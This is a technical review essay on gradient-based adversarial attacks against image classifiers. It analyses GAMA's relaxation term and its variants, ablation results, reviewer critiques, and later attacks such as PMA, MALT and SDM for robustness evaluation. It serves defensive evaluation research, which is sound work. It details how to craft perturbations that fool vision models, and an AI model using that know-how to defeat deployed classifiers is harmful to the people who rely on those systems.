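Sriramanan and colleagues took the idea of fading from graduated optimisation. This is a family of methods for functions with many peaks. The optimiser first climbs an easier version of the function, then gradually changes that version back into the original while it continues to climb. They illustrate it with a function of one variable,

$$g(x) = 1 - x(x-2)(x+1)^2 .$$

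Its slope is $-2(x+1)(2x^2 - 2x - 1)$, which is zero at three points: a low peak of height 1 at $x = -1$, a dip to about 0.65 at $x = -0.37$, and the highest peak, about 5.85, at $x = 1.37$. A search that starts at $x = -2$ and always moves uphill in small steps stops at the low peak, because the function decreases on both sides of it.

We now add $\lambda (x+2)^2$, the squared distance from the starting point multiplied by λ. With λ = 1, this raises the slope at $x = -1$ from 0 to 2, and the total slope is positive from −2 to about 1.70, so a climb from the starting point no longer stops at the low peak. As λ shrinks, the remaining peak moves back towards the original function's higher peak.

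| λ | Low peak | High peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | x ≈ 1.70 |
| 0.5 | none | x ≈ 1.55 |
| 0.25 | x ≈ −0.88 | x ≈ 1.46 |
| 0 | x = −1 | x ≈ 1.37 |

The trap comes back once λ drops below about 0.33, so the climber has to be past the dip by then. If λ fades too quickly, the climber is left on the wrong side of the dip, and if λ doesn't fade at all, the climber stays at 1.70, where the original function is only about 4.7. Similarly, if GAMA kept its relaxation term at full weight, the attack could get stuck at an output that is far from the clean one but not the best for fooling the model.

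Sriramanan and colleagues recorded accuracy and cross-entropy at each step of the attack on a ResNet-18 they had trained with TRADES. GAMA produced lower accuracy and higher cross-entropy than an attack on the margin alone. They concluded from the cross-entropy curve that the fade over the first 25 steps was crucial because it allowed the cross-entropy to rise.

### What the theory does not cover

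The one-dimensional example is a good illustration of the idea and weak evidence about neural networks. It adds the squared distance between two inputs, which is a plain parabola. GAMA adds the squared distance between two outputs of the network, and that quantity can have peaks and dips of its own. Nothing in the formula makes it smooth. (Using the distance between the images instead would be useless, since it would only push the attack towards the edges of the budget, where its early steps land anyway.)

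The method can make the result worse, even in one dimension. Plain uphill steps from $x = 2$ on the same function lead straight to the highest peak, at $x = 1.37$. With $3(x-2)^2$ added, the search goes past that peak to about $x = -2.05$, then ends on the low peak at $x = -1$ when the added term fades. The method works from $x = -2$ because the highest peak happens to be far from that start.

Hazan and colleagues described a class of functions for which one method of graduated optimisation comes close to the global maximum. The method smooths the function by averaging it over neighbourhoods that shrink as the search goes on. Sriramanan and colleagues cite this work and say only that they work "along similar lines". GAMA doesn't average anything, and they don't show that the loss of an image classifier belongs to the class that Hazan and colleagues described.

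Two reviewers of the paper by Sriramanan and colleagues pressed this point. One asked under what conditions the modified gradient should line up better with the best direction. The other wrote that there was no theoretical reason to expect a better objective, which would be acceptable if enough experiments backed up the intuition. After the rebuttal, this reviewer raised the score to 6 but not 7, because an empirical paper needed more careful experiments on what the term does to the network, not just pictures of the loss surface around single examples. That criticism seems right to me. The schematic drawings and surface plots make the mechanism plausible, but they cannot show how often it is the reason an attack succeeds.

 

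### Clean image or random start?

Another reviewer asked how the relaxation term could help at all. At the clean image, the squared distance and its gradient are both zero, so an attack that starts there takes its first step using only the margin term, which lowers the true class's score and raises the runner-up's. From the second step on, the relaxation term pushes the output further in the direction it has just moved, which has much the same effect as the margin term. The reviewer also thought the submitted code seemed to minimise the distance rather than maximise it. The rebuttal only partly settled these concerns, but the reviewer raised the score to accept.

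The objection depends on where the attack starts and on which output it uses as the reference. Sriramanan and colleagues are inconsistent about the reference. They compare the altered image with the clean image in their loss equation and their explanation of the gradient, but with the random start in their step-by-step algorithm for GAMA.

The objection mostly fails if the clean image is the reference, because the attack starts at a noisy corner and the relaxation term is active from the first step. If the random start is the reference, the objection applies in full. In the three-class example, the first step would then use only the margin weights (−1, +1, 0). Suppose this step moves the output from (0.60, 0.22, 0.18) to (0.50, 0.35, 0.15). With λ now at 48, the relaxation weights are (−9.6, +12.5, −2.9). They point the same way as the margin weights but are larger, so the noise has given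 the attack no information about class 3.

The term could still help in that version by keeping the attack close to the direction of its first step, but the clean image would no longer guide the attack. The paper doesn't state which reference produced its results, so anyone reproducing them should check the code that Sriramanan and colleagues released. For a new implementation, the clean image is the better choice by the paper's own reasoning, and storing its output takes no more memory than storing the output at the random start.

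### The Frank-Wolfe variant

GAMA-PGD, the version described so far, steps and then clips. GAMA-FW uses the same loss with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method from 1956 that never leaves the allowed region. At each step, it takes the corner that FGSM would choose with the current gradient, $\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$, and moves part of the way there:

$$\delta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\delta_t + \gamma\,\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L).$$

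The new change is a weighted average of two changes within the budget. A weighted average of two numbers between −ε and ε also lies between −ε and ε, so the attack doesn't need to project the new change back into the budget. It still has to clip the colours to their valid range.

Suppose a number starts 8 levels below its original value and its gradient stays positive. With γ = 0.5, GAMA-FW takes its change from −8 to 0, then to 4, 6 and 7, halving the remaining distance to +8 each time. GAMA-PGD would take the change to +8 in one step. If the gradient then turned negative, GAMA-FW would take the change from 7 to −0.5, while GAMA-PGD would take it from +8 back to −8.

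With γ set to 1, GAMA-FW makes exactly the same corner jumps as GAMA-PGD does in its first 60 steps. With a smaller γ, each position is a running average of the past gradient signs. At γ = 0.5, the latest sign has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. This averaging is much closer to real momentum than the relaxation term is, which may partly explain why GAMA-FW does well with few steps. Sriramanan and colleagues attribute its advantage to faster convergence. They recommend GAMA-FW for ten-step attacks, such as those inside multi-step training, and GAMA-PGD for testing a finished model with 100 steps. For 100-step runs of GAMA-FW, they start γ at 0.5 and divide it by 5 at steps 60 and 85.

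### The multi-targeted variant

GAMA-MT replaces the strongest rival in the margin with a fixed wrong class $t$:

$$L_t = p_t(\tilde x) - p_y(\tilde x) + \lambda \sum_i \left(p_i(\tilde x) - p_i(x)\right)^2 .$$

The attack runs once for each of the five wrong classes that the model ranks highest, and it succeeds on an image if any of the runs does. This takes 500 steps per image instead of 100. The limit of five keeps the amount of computation from growing with the number of classes, but the attack may never target a reachable class further down the list. For one leaderboard entry, Sriramanan and colleagues used 20 restarts that alternated between the ordinary GAMA loss and margin losses aimed at different classes.

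The choice of target has little effect at first. In the three-class example, aiming at class 2 gives total weights of (−11, +2, +9), and aiming at class 3 gives (−11, +1, +10). Both runs start by pushing towards class 3 and diverge only as λ falls. The run aimed at class 2 still has at least 75 steps without the relaxation term to move towards class 2.

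## How much stronger is a guided attack, and how much of that comes from the guidance?

In 2020 tests by Sriramanan and colleagues, one run of GAMA lowered the robust accuracy of published defences by 2 to 5 points more than PGD did. The guidance accounts for a small part of that difference. They tested the attack's components separately on only one network, where GAMA beat PGD by 2.3 points. About 60% of that lead came from replacing cross-entropy with an ordinary margin loss, and the relaxation term, which provides the guidance, contributed between 0.2 and 0.65 points.

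### Nine published networks

Sriramanan and colleagues attacked nine CIFAR-10 networks, each released by the developers of its defence, for 100 steps with a budget of 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES). The rival attacks were PGD on cross-entropy and untargeted versions of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks. The table names each network by the first author of its defence and gives its robust accuracy after a single run.

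| Network | PGD | Best other rival | GAMA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 61.86% | 60.85% (APGD-DLR) | 59.81% |
| Sehwag | 59.93% | 58.29% (FAB) | 57.51% |
| Wang, WideResNet | 62.63% | 57.53% (FAB) | 57.19% |
| Wang, ResNet-18 | 52.87% | 48.50% (FAB) | 48.12% |
| Hendrycks | 57.58% | 55.55% (FAB) | 55.24% |
| Rice | 57.25% | 54.34% (FAB) | 53.77% |
| Zhang (TRADES) | 55.60% | 53.92% (FAB) | 53.29% |
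| Mądry, ResNet-50 | 53.49% | 50.67% (FAB) | 50.04% |
| Wong | 46.42% | 44.51% (FAB) | 43.85% |

GAMA gave the lowest figure on all nine. Its lead over PGD ranges from 2.05 to 5.44 points and averages 3.2, but its lead over the best rival averages only 0.6 points and never exceeds 1.04. Most of the lead over PGD therefore reflects how weak PGD on cross-entropy is.

The practical case for GAMA depends more on its speed. FAB, the best rival on eight of the nine networks, takes about six times as long to run. A single GAMA run also beat the combined result of five FAB runs on every network, and at that rate the five runs took about 30 times as long.

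GAMA compares less favorably with the multi-targeted attack, which runs an ordinary margin attack against each of the five wrong classes that the network ranks highest. That takes 500 steps per image, the same as five runs of GAMA. When both used 500 steps, the multi-targeted attack was stronger on five networks, GAMA was stronger on three, and they tied on one, with no gap above 0.21 points. So with 500 steps, trying several classes in turn works about as well as guidance. Guidance is the better choice when only 100 steps are available, since one 100-step run of GAMA came within 0.4 points of the 500-step multi-targeted attack on all nine networks and slightly beat it on two. GAMA-MT, which combines the two methods, beat the plain multi-targeted attack on every network, by 0.14 to 0.35 points.

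Single runs of GAMA also came close to the AutoAttack ensemble. On eight adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, excluding Sriramanan and colleagues' own defences, accuracy under GAMA was at most 0.73 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, and on one network it was 0.01 points lower. With 20 restarts and a mixture of targets, Sriramanan and colleagues reduced the TRADES network's accuracy to 53.01%, compared with the 53.08% that Croce and Hein report for AutoAttack. This took 2,000 steps per image, while Xie and colleagues count 4,900 for AutoAttack.

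On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, one GAMA run beat AutoAttack on three of five earlier defences. On TRADES, for example, accuracy was 31.44% under GAMA and 31.66% under AutoAttack. This is weaker evidence about today's AutoAttack, because Sriramanan and colleagues describe an ensemble with five random restarts per attack, which doesn't match the current version, and an untargeted ensemble is likely to struggle with 100 classes.

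### Where the drop comes from

Sriramanan and colleagues ran six variants on the TRADES network to find out which parts of GAMA matter. Each row adds something to the one above it, except the last, which replaces the update rule.

| Attack | 100 steps | 100 steps, five runs | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 55.61% | 55.27% | 56.70% |
| PGD, margin in logits | 54.19% | 54.07% | 55.04% |
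| PGD, margin in probabilities | 53.94% | 53.80% | 54.87% |
| The same, plus the relaxation term | 53.73% | 53.54% | 54.96% |
| GAMA-PGD | 53.29% | 53.17% | 54.95% |
| GAMA-FW | 53.38% | 53.22% | 54.27% |

Over 100 steps, robust accuracy is 2.32 points lower with GAMA-PGD than in the first row. The logit margin, which Carlini and Wagner used in 2016, accounts for 1.42 of those points. Switching from logits to probabilities accounts for another 0.25, the relaxation term for 0.21, and whatever differs between the fourth and fifth rows for 0.44.

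The relaxation term's effect is probably real, though small. The difference of 0.21 points is 21 images out of 10,000, which could easily be luck if the attack's results varied much between runs, but they seem to vary little. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) ran GAMA's official code on 15 CIFAR-10 networks in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Five of these networks also appear in the 2020 comparison, and the two GAMA figures agree to within 0.03 points on all five.

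The 0.44 points are harder to attribute, because Sriramanan and colleagues don't state how the fourth and fifth rows differ. Both rows include the margin and the relaxation term, so the difference could be the fading of λ or the random-corner start. They discuss the rows in order and credit first the fading and then the start, which suggests that the start is the difference. The 10-step results are nearly the same in both rows, but they can't show which explanation is right, because λ stays constant in all the 10-step runs.

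Another of their experiments makes the start a much more likely answer than the alternative. They attacked a network trained with GAT, their own defence, and varied only the relaxation term's weight and how quickly it faded.

| Starting λ | Fades to zero over | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no guidance) | – | 48.40% | 30.14% |
| 50 | 25 steps | 47.76% | 29.24% |
| 50 | 50 steps | 47.88% | 29.40% |
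| 50 | 100 steps | 50.64% | 32.22% |
| 10 (20 on ImageNet-100) | never | 49.78% | 32.80% |

The attack is weaker with guidance that never fades, or fades only at the very end, than with no guidance. A constant λ should therefore have made the fourth row of the ablation worse than the third, but it is better, so that row probably already included the fading. That leaves the random-corner start as the main difference.

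GAMA's step-size schedule may also have contributed. Antoniou and colleagues tested an unguided attack on the same TRADES network, first with small fixed steps and then with GAMA's schedule. Robust accuracy was 53.41% with the fixed steps and 53.29% with the schedule. A difference of that size could explain about a quarter of the 0.44 points.

None of the six variants has a corner start without the relaxation term, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. If the start helps every attack equally, the guidance accounts for 0.21 points on this network. If the start helps only because it makes the relaxation term effective, the two together account for 0.65 points. The GAT experiment supports the higher figure, since turning on guidance that faded over 25 steps lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on ImageNet-100. But GAT uses the same distance term in training,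 so a network trained with it may respond to the attack in an unusual way.

Guidance helped much less when Sriramanan and colleagues combined it with cross-entropy, with gains of only 0.13 and 0.08 points on the same two GAT networks. This fits the idea that the relaxation term helps by bringing in classes that the margin loss leaves out. Cross-entropy already includes every rival class, so the term adds less to it.

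### Short attacks and restarts

Adding the relaxation term to a 10-step PGD attack made the attack very slightly weaker, raising robust accuracy from 54.87% to 54.96%. Sriramanan and colleagues say the term works by giving the attack a better initial direction, but that should help most in short attacks, which have few steps to recover from a bad start.

This is weaker evidence against their explanation than it first appears, because the 10-step attacks kept λ constant, and constant guidance was also harmful in the longer GAT experiment. A fairer test would be a 10-step attack that faded the guidance term out after two or three steps, but their ablation doesn't include one.

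The Frank-Wolfe update made the short attacks stronger. In 10 steps, GAMA-FW lowered accuracy to 54.27%, 0.68 points below GAMA-PGD, and was almost as strong as 100 steps of PGD on the logit margin. Sriramanan and colleagues didn't test Frank-Wolfe without the relaxation term, so the guidance may have contributed nothing to this gain. With 100 steps, the two update rules perform almost equally well.

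They also report that GAMA depends less on its random start than other attacks do. The averages over the nine networks narrowly support this. Going from one run to five lowered GAMA's figure by 0.18 points, FAB's by 0.23 and APGD-DLR's by 0.28. On the TRADES network, the margin loss seems to be the reason, since four extra runs lowered the figure by 0.34 points for cross-entropy but by only 0.12 for both the logit margin and the full GAMA.

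However, restarts can't replace the combination of GAMA's relaxation term and corner start. Five runs on the plain probability margin reached 53.80%, while a single GAMA run reached a stronger 53.29%.

### The failure on MNIST

GAMA did badly against one defence on MNIST, Wong's form of single-step adversarial training. The table compares the MNIST network with one trained by the same method on CIFAR-10.

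| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 500 steps | 46.03% | 91.37% |
| GAMA-PGD | 43.85% | 87.27% |
| Square Attack | 52.46% | 79.66% |
| AutoAttack | 43.12% | 79.02% |

GAMA overestimated this network's robustness on MNIST by at least 8 points. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, found nearly all of the adversarial examples that GAMA missed on its own. On CIFAR-10, however, Square Attack was more than 8 points weaker than GAMA. Sriramanan and colleagues attribute GAMA's failure on MNIST to gradient masking, which guided attacks are still vulnerable to.

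The problem was milder on the other four adversarially trained MNIST networks from earlier work, where GAMA's figures were 0.55 to 1.92 points above AutoAttack's. Guidance also had little effect on MNIST in the GAT experiment, lowering robust accuracy from 93.06% to 93.00%. The claim that GAMA needs few restarts is also less well supported on MNIST. For a public leaderboard of attacks on TRADES networks, Sriramanan and colleagues used 1,000 restarts on MNIST, compared with 20 on CIFAR-10.

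An evaluator who runs only GAMA would therefore miss the most important weakness in a network like Wong's. Evaluators should also run a gradient-free attack, particularly on single-step defences.

### What the reviewers doubted

One NeurIPS reviewer of Sriramanan and colleagues' paper suspected that rival attacks were badly set up, which would make GAMA look better. In the submitted paper, the multi-targeted attack aimed at five random classes, while the original method chooses the classes with the highest scores. It also left 66% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after one restart, where the reviewer expected about 55% or lower. The published version targets the top five classes. The objection mattered because this stronger baseline is the one that matches GAMA at an equal number of steps.

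Two reviewers found the figures for Mądry's model suspicious. Sriramanan and colleagues reported 50.67% accuracy under FAB, while Croce and Hein had reported 45.37%. GAMA, supposedly the stronger attack, left accuracy at about 50%, although AutoAttack was known to reduce it to 44%. The figures probably come from different networks trained by the same method. The published table labels its model as a ResNet-50 and cites a software library by Engstrom and colleagues. When Antoniou and colleagues later tested the ResNet-50 listed under Engstrom's name on RobustBench, they got 50.67% under FAB and 50.05% under GAMA. The Mądry row in the first table therefore cannot be compared with the 44.04% for his original network.

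The same reviewer who questioned the multi-targeted attack asked whether Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step for each number, would work better than signed gradient steps. Sriramanan and colleagues added a test of Adam with GAMA, searching over step sizes and fading schedules. The best version reached 53.66% on the TRADES network, compared with 53.29% for signed steps.

The reviewer also wanted to see Adam with the margin loss alone, in case a better optimiser removed the need for the new term. Xie and colleagues have since made that comparison on six networks. Signed steps beat Adam on all six, by 0.6 to 1.2 points with the logit margin. Xie and colleagues used a single initial learning rate, so a better-tuned Adam might close some of the gap, but there is no sign that the choice of optimiser exaggerated GAMA's advantage.

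Another reviewer noticed that GAMA's first step size of 2ε resembles APGD's, and asked whether the guided loss had been tried inside APGD. The published ablation doesn't cover this. The experiment would have been useful because the guided and unguided attacks in the main comparison also use different step-size schedules.

A third reviewer of Sriramanan and colleagues' paper thought its results showed that the distance term helped "to a very limited extent" and that the margin loss contributed much more. The ablation supports this, though the meta-reviewer still called the work "a strong paper".

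### Later tests

The 2020 measurements have held up, but later tests give less reason to think that the clean output is the main source of GAMA's strength. Antoniou and colleagues compared GAMA with an unguided attack that switches loss twice during the run, from cross-entropy to the logit margin and then to AutoAttack's DLR loss. Both attacks took 100 steps and used GAMA's step-size schedule. The unguided attack did as well or better on 13 of the 15 networks, but the gap was at most 0.20 points in either direction on 14 of the 15, so the attacks are better described as equal.

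The exception was a network trained with geometry-aware adversarial training, which gives some training images more weight than others. GAMA left 60.72% accuracy, while the loss-switching attack left 59.62%. PGD on the logit margin, with small fixed steps, was also stronger than GAMA, leaving 60.40%. Five runs of GAMA lowered accuracy only to 60.28%. Cross-entropy was weakest, leaving 66.67%, so losses that depend on probabilities may work poorly against this network, but Antoniou and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

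GAMA was also about as strong as margin decomposition, the attack that Ma and colleagues designed for imbalanced gradients. In single runs, GAMA was stronger on seven of the 15 networks and margin decomposition on the other eight. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), from the same group as GAMA, reports a similar result on another ResNet-18, with 51.40% for GAMA and 51.47% for margin decomposition. The multi-targeted GAMA-MT reached 50.90% on that network, 0.02 points above AutoAttack.

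Later work best supports the switch from logits to probabilities. In 2024, Xie and colleagues, who don't cite GAMA, proposed the same probability margin as a new loss. It beat cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on all 29 leaderboard networks they tested, without any guidance. The gain over the best of those three losses was 0.03 to 0.75 points on CIFAR-10 and averaged 1.22 points on ImageNet.

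Their full attack also shows that starting with a different loss can help without guidance. It applies margin decomposition to the probability margin, spending the first 25 of its 100 steps on a single term. On the ten CIFAR-10 networks, this lowered robust accuracy by 0.66 to 1.06 points compared with PGD on the probability margin throughout. GAMA, which also changes its loss after 25 steps, lowered robust accuracy by 0.65 points compared with the same kind of baseline on the TRADES network. The networks and step sizes differ, so these results aren't enough to rank the two attacks.

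The benefit of GAMA's early phase may therefore come mostly from following some other loss first and then returning to the margin loss. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would measure the distance from an arbitrary output instead of the clean one and leave the rest of GAMA unchanged.

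## What other ways of strengthening an attack exist, and which are strongest now?

GAMA guides its search with the model's output on the clean image. Other attacks use a list of target classes, a random direction, the progress of the loss or the slopes of the class scores. In published tests at a fixed budget, the Probability Margin Attack (PMA) has the best claim to be the strongest single attack. It uses GAMA's margin loss without the relaxation term, and it comes within 0.4 points of AutoAttack in about 3% of the time. Combining PMA with a targeted form of APGD, AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD, gives an ensemble that beats AutoAttack in a quarter of the time. Xie and colleagues, who proposed both PMA and the ensemble, did not test them against GAMA.

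### Choosing the target class

The multi-targeted attack runs one search for each wrong class. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues proposed it in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019). It rests on an identity:

$$\max_{\delta}\,\max_{t \neq y}\,(z_t - z_y) \;=\; \max_{t \neq y}\,\max_{\delta}\,(z_t - z_y).$$

An ordinary margin attack tries to solve the left side in one run, and its target changes whenever a different wrong class gets the highest score. The right side fixes the target $t$, finds the best change to the input for that target, and then takes the best result over all targets. Both sides have the same answer, but a search with a fixed target can't switch to a less promising class partway through. Running the attack once per wrong class would take 999 runs per image on ImageNet, so evaluators usually target only the few wrong classes with the highest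 scores.

A high score doesn't always mean that a class is easy to reach. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) chooses targets by treating the model as nearly linear at the scale of the perturbation. For a linear model, the smallest ℓ∞ change that lifts class $t$ above the true class has a simple formula:

$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{z_y - z_t}{\sum_i |g_i|},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $z_t - z_y$. A class that is far behind but gains quickly can be closer than the runner-up. In the earlier one-number example, class B was 2 behind and gained 1.5 per unit, so reaching it took a change of 1.33. Class C was 3 behind but gained 3.5 per unit, so it took only 0.86. With a budget of 1, only C was within reach, and this formula picks it out before the attack takes a step.

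MALT then runs only APGD on the chosen targets. In the reported tests, it fooled the model on every image where AutoAttack succeeded, plus several more, and ran five times faster on ImageNet. The speed is plausible, since a better list of targets removes the need for AutoAttack's other attacks. However, the formula depends on gradients at the clean image, so a defence that masks its gradients could also spoil the choice of target.

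### Changing the start, the layers or the step size

Random restarts often waste effort because different noise in the pixels can produce nearly the same output. Tashiro, Song and Ermon addressed this in *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (2020) by spreading out the starting outputs. Their method draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class, takes a few gradient steps to increase the weighted sum of the logits, and starts the real attack from there. Like GAMA, it begins by changing the output, but it picks the direction of change at random, while GAMA amplifies whatever change the noise has already caused. Their method therefore relies more on having several restarts.

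A later attack, Adaptive Auto Attack, adjusts its starting directions as it runs. Xie and colleagues limited it to 100 steps on seven CIFAR-10 networks, and each network kept at least half a percentage point more accuracy than it did under PMA. Adaptive Auto Attack was designed to speed up AutoAttack over a longer run, so this test may understate its strength.

LAFEAT, which Yu, Gao and Xu published in 2021, also uses the network's intermediate layers. The attacker trains small classifiers to predict the class from these layers and adds their losses to the usual one. If the last layers give a poor gradient, the earlier ones may still give a useful one. This requires extra training for every model tested. Xie and colleagues describe LAFEAT but do not include it in their comparison.

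Auto-PGD (APGD) changes how the search moves. At set checkpoints, it looks at the steps since the last one. If the loss rose in fewer than three quarters of them, or the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, the attack halves its step and returns to the best image so far. Each update also keeps part of the previous one, as momentum. Croce and Hein paired this with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

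$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 10 multiplies the top and the bottom by 10, so DLR stays the same.

For an attack that uses only gradient signs, this offers little over the logit margin, whose gradient also keeps its direction when the logits grow. While the attack is failing, DLR's denominator also makes it push the third-highest logit down. That seems to be a slight handicap, since DLR was weaker than the logit margin in plain PGD on 28 of the 29 networks that Xie and colleagues tested.

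### The Probability Margin Attack

PMA maximises the same probability margin as GAMA, $p_{\max} - p_y$. Its gradient, given earlier, is a weighted sum of the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy, with weight $p_y$, and the gradient of cross-entropy targeted at the strongest rival, with weight $p_{\max}$. The gradient of the logit margin is the sum of the same two gradients with equal weights, because $z_{\max} - z_y = \log p_{\max} - \log p_y$.

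The probability margin's weights change during the attack without needing a schedule. While the true class is far ahead, $p_y$ is the larger weight, and the untargeted part pushes up every rival. As the strongest rival catches up, the two weights become equal and the influence of the other classes shrinks to zero. In the three-class example with an output of (0.60, 0.22, 0.18), class 3's logit had a weight of +0.07 and class 2's had +0.30. At (0.42, 0.40, 0.18), class 3's weight is only 0.004, while class 2's is 0.41. When the top two classes tie, the gradient points in the same direction as the logit margin's.

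PMA takes its structure from Ma and colleagues' margin decomposition, which attacks one term of the margin before attacking both. In a 100-step run, the two stages are:

1. For 25 steps, either lower $p_y$ or raise $p_{\max}$, alternating between restarts.
2. For 75 steps, raise $p_{\max} - p_y$.

The step size starts each stage at 2ε and falls smoothly to almost zero. In the published algorithm, the first run lowers $p_y$, and Xie and colleagues got their best results from a single run. The gradient of $-p_y$ is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a positive number, so the two gradients have the same signs. A standard PMA run is therefore 25 steps of PGD on cross-entropy followed by 75 on the probability margin.

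The exact switching point matters little. Ending the first stage anywhere from step 15 to step 30 changed robust accuracy by at most 0.07 points on six networks. Splitting the 100 steps among five restarts weakened the attack on all six by 0.23 to 0.46 points, presumably because each run was too short.

The table gives the average robust accuracy of the ten CIFAR-10 networks in Xie and colleagues' comparison, with the maximum number of steps per image.

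| Attack | Steps | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 70.55% |
| PGD, probability margin | 100 | 68.26% |
| PGD, rescaled cross-entropy | 100 | 67.67% |
| PGD, alternating losses | 100 | 67.65% |
| Margin decomposition | 100 | 67.60% |
| PMA | 100 | 67.48% |
| AutoAttack | 4,900 | 67.40% |
| PMA, then targeted APGD | 1,000 | 67.32% |
| All 17 attacks combined | 4,100 | 67.20% |

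PMA was the strongest single attack on all 29 networks, including those for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its lead over the best rival ranged from 0.01 to 0.19 percentage points and averaged 0.09, or about nine images in 10,000. Such a consistent lead is unlikely to be luck, but it is too small to make much difference to an evaluation.

The probability margin alone doesn't explain PMA's lead. When both losses were used with plain PGD, the probability margin was weaker on 28 of the 29 networks than cross-entropy on rescaled logits, which Yu and Xu proposed in 2023 to remedy rounding errors. The exception was an ImageNet network that mixes two classifiers, where accuracy fell to 59.20% under the probability margin and 62.53% under the rescaled loss. PMA overtook the rescaled loss on the other 28 only with its first stage and step schedule.

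An indirect comparison suggests that GAMA would come close to PMA. Antoniou and colleagues found that GAMA and their alternating-loss attack were about equal on older networks. In the table, PMA beats the alternating-loss attack by 0.17 points on average, so if GAMA still matches that attack on newer networks, it would trail PMA by a similar amount. A direct test would be more convincing and easy to run.

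Xie and colleagues write that PMA surpassed AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 networks, but their table shows it ahead by 0.03 points on two and tied on the third. Over all 29 networks, PMA left 0.12 points more accuracy than AutoAttack on average, and 0.37 at worst. On one ImageNet network, PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328. This speed let Xie and colleagues run PMA on a million web images, which they estimated would have taken AutoAttack several months.

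### What happens when the model is too confident

Extreme confidence can make the gradient of a probability margin vanish, as explained earlier, but not that of the logit margin or DLR. For example, suppose a model's logits are 5 for the true class, 3 for the strongest rival and 1 for a third class, and all three are multiplied by 10 or 100. The table shows the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the original logits of the true class and the rival, computed with 32-bit numbers.

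| Loss | Original logits | × 10 | × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin | −0.22 and +0.21 | 0 and +0.00000004 | 0 and 0 |
| Logit margin | −1 and +1 | −10 and +10 | −100 and +100 |
| DLR | −0.125 and +0.25 | −0.125 and +0.25 | −0.125 and +0.25 |

At ten times the original scale, the probability margin no longer lowers the true class's score, and at a hundred times it gives no direction. Both logit-based losses still give the same direction as before.

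Real defences can saturate in this way. Croce and Hein showed this when they scaled down one defence's logits and PGD began to work. Their test used cross-entropy, so it is only indirect evidence about probability margins. The probability margin won on all 29 leaderboard networks, which suggests that saturation is not a serious problem there, perhaps because adversarial training tends to produce less confident models. GAMA did worse than a plain logit margin on the network trained with geometry-aware adversarial training, so that network would be a good place to look for saturation. Dividing its logits by 10 before the softmax and running GAMA again would show whether confidence was the cause.

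That check is cheap enough to run on any model. Alternatively, an evaluator can follow the probability-based attack with one that uses logits.

### A newer attack with more stages

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposed another attack on the probability margin, called Sequential Difference Maximization. A 100-step run has two cycles, each with five stages of ten steps. The first stage lowers the true class's probability. The second to fifth stages each raise the margin while also lowering one lower-ranked probability, starting with the second-highest and ending with the fifth.

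The early stages are more familiar than they look. Lowering $p_y$ gives the same signed steps as cross-entropy. In the second stage, while the attack is failing, the second-highest probability belongs to the strongest rival itself. The loss then reduces to the probability margin divided by a constant:

$$\frac{p_{\max} - p_y}{p_{\max} - p_{(2)} + 10^{-10}} = \frac{p_{\max} - p_y}{10^{-10}},$$

where $p_{(2)}$ is the second-highest probability. SDM thus starts with PMA's two losses in PMA's order, and its new ingredient is what happens in stages three to five. There the denominator is the gap between the rival and a weaker class, much as in DLR, and the attack pushes that weaker class down.

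Liu and colleagues collected 190 images on which a margin attack had fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 but PGD had not. SDM fooled the model on 170 of them. The images PGD produced in its failed attacks had a higher average cross-entropy than those from the margin attack's successes, which confirms that PGD had been maximizing the wrong loss.

In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, SDM fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-34 on 58.79% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 57.28% for APGD and 56.55% for PGD. The advantage disappeared at larger budgets, with APGD reaching 92.93% and SDM 92.63% at 16/255. The comparison included only PGD, a Carlini-Wagner margin attack and APGD alongside SDM, so it doesn't show whether the extra stages improve on PMA or GAMA. Liu and colleagues say SDM's main limitation is that they had to find good values for the cycles, stages and steps by trial and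 error.

### Ranking attacks on equal terms

Each of these attacks won in a comparison that its own developers designed. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tried to make the comparisons fairer in *AttackBench*. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and gave each attack at most 2,000 queries per image. Each forward or backward pass counts as one query, and an ordinary gradient step uses one of each, so the limit allows about 1,000 steps.

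AttackBench scores an attack over all budgets rather than at one. For each image, it records the smallest change with which the attack fooled the model. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives a curve, and a stronger attack has less area under it. The reference curve comes from an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image. The attack's optimality on a model is

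$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*},$$

where $\rho$ is clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best attack fools the model on every image, and $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the two curves. Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and $\varepsilon_0$ is 40 colour levels, so that $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 36. If the best attack's area is 12 and the tested attack's is 13.2, its optimality is 22.8/24, or 95%. The final score is the average over models.

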